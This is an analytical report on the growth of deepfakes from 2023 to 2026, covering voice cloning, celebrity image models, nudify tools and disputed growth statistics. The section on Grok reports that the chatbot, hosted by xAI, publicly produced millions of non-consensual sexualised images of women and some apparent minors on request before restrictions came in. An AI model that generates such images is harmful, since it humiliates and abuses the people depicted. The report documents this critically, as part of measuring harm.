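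Midjourney introduced a payment barrier of this kind in late March 2023, when it paused free image generation because of "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". "Trial abuse" could mean that people were making harmful pictures or that they were exploiting the free trial. Identity checks would not have prevented the Trump images, because Higgins posted them under his own name. Midjourney would have needed a content rule like DALL-E 2's ban on images of public figures.

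A developer that lets people download a model's weights loses nearly all of these controls. It can ask for identification before the download, but anyone who passes the check can share the file. The model then runs on the user's computer, where the user can remove any filter and the developer never sees the prompt or the picture. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) points out that each downloaded model can generate a potentially limitless number of deepfakes.

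Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a licence. According to Willison, its terms included bans on breaking the law and generating false information, but the company had no way to check whether users complied. The rules were also looser than those for DreamStudio, the company's hosted service, which prohibited all sexual material. The Decoder reported that the open model's rules prohibited such material only without the consent of people "who might see it", which did not protect the person depicted.

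The main obstacles left were the need for a strong graphics card and the effort of installing the software. These could still keep out the casual users Ajder had in mind, but volunteers were already making installation easier in the first week.

### ElevenLabs and the cloned voice

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by former Google and Palantir employees, opened a public test of its speech service in January 2023. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) explained that a user uploaded a few minutes of someone's speech, typed any text and received a realistic recording in that person's voice. The company said it had developed the technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games. At first, anyone could use the service anonymously and for free.

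Misuse began within days. Users of the web forum 4chan used cloned voices of Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and others to say racist, transphobic and violent things, according to Vice's *AI-Generated Voice Firm Clamps Down After 4chan Makes Celebrity Voices for Abuse* (2023). In one clip, Watson appeared to read from *Mein Kampf*. Someone else used the tool to alter a video so that President Joe Biden seemed to announce a nuclear attack on Russia. Another fake, in which Biden attacked transgender people, combined a cloned voice with real news footage and altered mouth movements. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, though Lajka found that most Twitter users realised he was unlikely to have said it.

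On 30 January ElevenLabs (2023) acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and said it could trace any recording back to the user who made it. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* described limits the company was considering, including asking for payment details or identification, requiring a sample of the voice reading a set text, and checking every cloning request by hand. By 1 February the company had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). It also promised to ban abusive accounts and launch a tool for detecting AI-generated audio.

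ElevenLabs adopted a payment check about two months before Ajder recommended one to ABC News. Such a check identifies the customer but does not show that the owner of the voice has agreed. A recording of the set text would be better evidence of agreement, because a stranger cannot easily get a film star to read a particular sentence aloud.

Tracing and banning also come late, and Farid told Lajka that by then "the damage is done". A year later, after a fake Biden recording had gone out urging people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, ElevenLabs banned an account over it, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported for Bloomberg.

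People could avoid the fee by using a free model. The Associated Press used one online to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. In May 2023 the security company Recorded Future (2023) noted that ElevenLabs charged for custom voices, but concluded that such services still made impersonation easier for inexperienced English-speaking fraudsters.

In 2019, Ajder judged voice cloning "far less accessible" than face swapping, and he and his colleagues had found only one downloadable voice-cloning app. That judgement no longer held by September 2023, when he told the European Science-Media Hub that software could accurately clone a voice from a few minutes of recordings.

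In June 2024 he went further and told TechInformed that audio was "by far the most potent deepfake type". He said that a sound file contains less information to check than a video, and that people are better at judging what they see than what they hear. He also said there had been "extensive cases" of voice-clone attacks on businesses in 2019, but that the evidence often stayed private. His own 2019 report had found no concrete evidence of voice cloning in the best-known case. He may have learned of other cases privately, but the public evidence for 2019 remains thin.

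One of his main examples was a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, that circulated around Remembrance Day in 2023. Its makers presented it as a leaked private conversation, which Ajder said made it harder for the media to verify. He thought Khan was right to fear that it would inflame the far right, but doubted that it would have affected a mayoral election, because it appealed to people who already believed such things about Khan.

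## 2024 to 2026: growth in volume and how well it is measured

In October 2024, WIRED counted at least 50 Telegram bots that turned ordinary photos of women into explicit images or videos, as VICE's *‘Nudify’ Deepfake Bots on Telegram Are Up to 4 Million Monthly Users* reported. Together, the bots listed over four million monthly users. Ajder, who had found one undressing bot on Telegram in 2020, told WIRED that use had since grown by orders of magnitude.

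The figure of four million monthly users adds up the bots' own statistics, so someone who tried five bots in a month would be counted five times. It is about 88 times the 45,615 members of the 2020 bot's main channel, but channel members and monthly users are different measures. If the average user tried five bots, there were about 800,000 people, or 18 times the 2020 membership. WIRED also searched for as many bots as it could find, while the 2020 study followed one. A tenfold rise therefore seems likely, but the hundredfold rise that "orders of magnitude" implies is harder to support.

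### Models built to depict one person

Some people download a model and make the pictures themselves instead of getting finished ones from a Telegram bot. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured the supply of such models up to December 2024. The researchers collected metadata from Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites that host models, but did not generate any images, for ethical reasons.

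On Civitai they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", a tag almost always used for models that make photorealistic pictures of a real person. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRA files, small add-ons that let a base model reproduce a particular person's face. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

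The researchers then hand-labelled a different sample of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an open-weight image model released in August 2024. They judged 2,083 of these to be deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. The paper's abstract seems to apply the 96% to all of the nearly 35,000 models, but it comes from this smaller sample, which left out models that few people had downloaded. In a check of Civitai's 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women.

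Flux appears to have accelerated the growth of deepfake models. They made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants in the sample and 29% of the Flux variants. By December 2024 they accounted for 44% of the new Flux LoRA files on Civitai. Some uploaders said they trained models on as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could produce results in 15 minutes. Such a card is expensive, but only the person who makes the file needs it for training.

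A download count doesn't measure how many people downloaded the models, because one person may collect dozens. It also doesn't measure how many images they made, or how many of those were sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so they had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count starts from zero in the month Civitai launched, so some of the growth is the growth of the website, but it also leaves out every model that people kept or shared privately.

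About half of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a celebrity model had uploaded just one. The other 1,407 had uploaded 96% of the models, and one of them had uploaded 975. A hosting site could therefore create the friction Ajder describes and considerably slow the supply of new models by banning a few hundred accounts. Civitai's rules covered the example pictures on a model's page but did not clearly prohibit models of real people who had not consented. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed, but still hosted almost 200 deepfake models.

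### A ticked box for voice cloning

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested whether six voice cloning companies checked for consent, by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box, or make a similar statement, to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

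Descript asked for a recording of someone reading a consent statement, though Consumer Reports thought a user could easily get around this. Resemble AI also had somewhat better protections, but they could fail too.

In January 2023, ElevenLabs considered requiring users to record a set text, but two years later the testers still got past its consent check by ticking a box. The test supports Ajder's claim that cloning a voice had become easy, and it identifies obstacles that companies could have added at little cost. It does not measure how often criminals use these services.

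### Undressing on a social network

Websites that undress people in photos remained cheap and easy to find. ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, reported in *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that most of these tools offered some free use and that prices started at about $1 an image. One of DeepNude's successors charged the same in 2019. ISD also traced more than 5.7 million visits to such tools from mainstream social media, three-quarters of them from YouTube, X, Reddit and Facebook.

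Ajder wanted platforms to cut off the kind of access these referrals provide. Payment companies have less control over the sites than it appears. ISD found that many sites displayed familiar payment logos but routed the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries.

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the clothes of women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. They no longer had to leave the platform to do this, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A summary in an international database of AI incidents, the OECD's *Grok AI Generated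 Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), gave a figure of about three million images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably showed minors.

Even with every image in public view, the early estimates varied enormously. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images *an hour* over one day. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, described the same finding as 6,700 *in 24 hours*. The later totals can settle which is right:

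$$6{,}700 \times 24 \times 12 \approx 1.9 \text{ million}, \qquad 6{,}700 \times 12 \approx 80{,}000$$

Over the twelve days to 9 January, the hourly rate gives a total close to the New York Times figure and the daily rate gives one far below it, so Bloomberg's version is almost certainly correct. The detection company Copyleaks had estimated about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December, or 1,440 a day, which is less than a hundredth of Oh's rate. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and the estimate covered an earlier day and a narrower category.

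At Oh's rate, Grok took about 16 hours to match the 104,852 images that users of the 2020 Telegram bot had shared in a year. This is one of the fairer comparisons available, since both figures count public, sexualised images, but it still exaggerates the growth in abuse. The 2020 figure leaves out pictures that users kept private, whereas Grok posted them in public by default. Also, the 2020 bot produced fake nudes, while many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear.

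Grok also complicates the contrast between open-weight models and hosted services, because a company that hosts a model can add friction but may choose not to. xAI ran the model itself and could have refused these requests from the start. According to the OECD summary, it imposed restrictions only after widespread harm and a public outcry.

### Why the counts do not form one curve

It is tempting to line these figures up by date and draw a curve through them, but they measure different things:

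| What the figure counts | Period | Figure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public deepfake videos | Summer 2019 | 14,678 | Researchers finding another large site |
| Images shared by users of one Telegram bot | To July 2020 | 104,852 | Users posting more of what they made |
| People visiting undressing websites | September 2023 | 24 million | Curiosity after news coverage |
| Monthly users listed by Telegram bots | October 2024 | Over 4 million | One person trying several bots |
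| Downloads of "Celebrity" models | November 2022 to December 2024 | 14.9 million | Growth of Civitai as a whole |
| Visits to ten undressing websites | October 2025 | Over 10 million | The same people returning |
| Sexualised images posted by Grok | Late December 2025 to early January 2026 | 1.8 to 3 million | A broader definition of "sexualised" |

Some of these figures are totals at one moment, others cover a single month, and the download count can only go up. To convert them to a common unit, a researcher would need to know how many images a typical user makes, how many a downloaded model produces, and how many of the results people publish. Nobody has good figures for any of these.

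Combining the two counts of website traffic in one curve could misleadingly suggest that the audience fell by more than half. Fortune (2023) reported an estimate by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023. Indicator reported more than 10 million visits in October 2025, but it included only ten leading sites, and it found that traffic to one of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled from its monthly average earlier in the year.

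Repeated measurements of the same thing are more useful. One example is Clothoff's traffic, though a single site can also grow because a rival closes. Another is the number of new celebrity models on Civitai, which rose from a handful in late 2022 to almost 2,400 in December 2024. Both are good evidence of growth in one part of the market, but neither gives a rate for deepfakes in general.

### Where the 900% figure came from

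Some publications still give a single growth rate for all deepfakes. Yildirim (2026) wrote in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that the number of deepfakes online grew by roughly 900% a year from 2023 to 2025. Fortune (2025) had published the same claim six months earlier in an article by a computer scientist who studies deepfakes. That article cited an estimate by the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike of 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 and about eight million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%".

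The arithmetic is wrong. Eight million is 16 times 500,000, and the increase took two years:

$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000}} = \sqrt{16} = 4$$

The number therefore quadrupled each year, which is growth of 300%. Growth of 900% a year would mean a tenfold increase each year, from 500,000 to five million in 2024 and 50 million in 2025. Using the same two numbers, Miyachi (2026), in *Deepfakes Year in Review*, gave annual growth as "nearing 1,500%", which is actually the increase over the whole two years.

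DeepStrike was not the original source of the two numbers either. Khalil's *Deepfake Statistics 2025*, an earlier version of its page, listed them among other statistics on AI fraud. DeepStrike's current page attributes them to the UK government, notes that they imply fourfold annual growth, and advises readers to use them only for a sense of scale. This account is fairly credible because DeepStrike sells security and has little to gain from correcting an alarming number downwards.

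IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* described the eight million as a projection for 2025, so it may not be a count. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to separate files or to shares. If it includes shares, one popular video could raise it substantially.

The 900% growth figure is older than the period it supposedly describes. Letzing (2021) wrote in *How to tell reality from a deepfake?*, published on the World Economic Forum's website that April, that the number of deepfake videos was rising by an estimated 900% a year. Lujambio (2023), in *Deepfakes Increase by 900% Annually*, attributed the figure to the Forum and dated the growth to between 2019 and 2020. The World Economic Forum (2025) was still using the figure in the present tense in July 2025. Most likely, someone attached this old rate to the new estimates for 2023 and 2025 without checking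 that they matched.

Even for 2019 to 2020, the World Economic Forum's rate does not match the counts by Ajder's own company, which rose from 14,678 videos to 49,081 in about a year, an increase of about 234%. Another organisation may have searched more widely and found more.

In newer figures on DeepStrike's page, a study of media reports verified 821 deepfake attacks and 3.46 million related files in the first half of 2026. Doubling the file count to cover a full year gives 6.9 million, which could easily be mistaken for a fall from eight million in 2025. DeepStrike warns against this comparison because the study counted only files connected to attacks in the news.

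### Does more production mean more deception?

By the end of 2025, people could also generate convincing video from a short written prompt with tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo. According to the article in Fortune, such fakes now reliably fooled ordinary viewers on low-resolution video calls and social media. But some researchers doubt that more and better fakes will mislead many more people about politics.

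In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that the supply of false content already far exceeded the demand for it. Most people see little misinformation, and a small group who seek it out see most of it. Extra supply has to compete for the same limited attention. Better quality may not make much difference either, since photo editing had long allowed people to make convincing fakes, and a real picture with a false caption often works just as well. They also cited evidence that tailoring messages to each reader has only modest effects on what people believe.

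Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton tested part of this argument against the 2024 elections. They reviewed 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would usually have been low.

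Their review is better evidence about the role of AI than about the effect of the fakes. The people responsible might have achieved the same result by hiring an editor or impersonator for a modest sum, but they would not necessarily have done so. The review also covers only cases that journalists noticed, so it would tend to miss a cloned voice in a private message. Still, 39 deceptive cases in a year of elections around the world is a small number compared with the millions of files in the volume estimates.

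Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Even if he is right, people can watch a fake without believing it, or believe it without changing their vote. Viewers may also get better at spotting fakes. Yildirim described an experiment at the Australian National University in which some participants learned to recognise AI-generated faces with nearly perfect accuracy.

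In 2024, Ajder's position on elections was close to that of the sceptics, as his doubts about the effect of the Sadiq Khan recording showed. He disagrees with them about subtler influence. In 2023 he suggested that an image can change how people see a politician while they scroll past it. Simon and his colleagues would expect such an effect to be small, and neither side has measured it for deepfakes. The liar's dividend is a separate matter, because it does not depend on a deepfake persuading anyone.

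The sceptics' argument is much weaker for fraud. A political fake has to reach and persuade many voters, but a fraudster needs to convince only one person with access to money. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in one deepfake fraud, according to the World Economic Forum. Cheaper tools let criminals make more attempts, and they can profit even if nearly all those attempts fail.

Deepfake image abuse can harm people without deceiving anyone. On X, users typed their requests to Grok in public and the altered pictures appeared underneath, so anyone who saw the exchange could tell that the images were fake. The women in them were still humiliated in front of strangers and people they knew. Because each additional image can do this kind of harm, growth in production is a more direct measure of the damage here than it is in politics.
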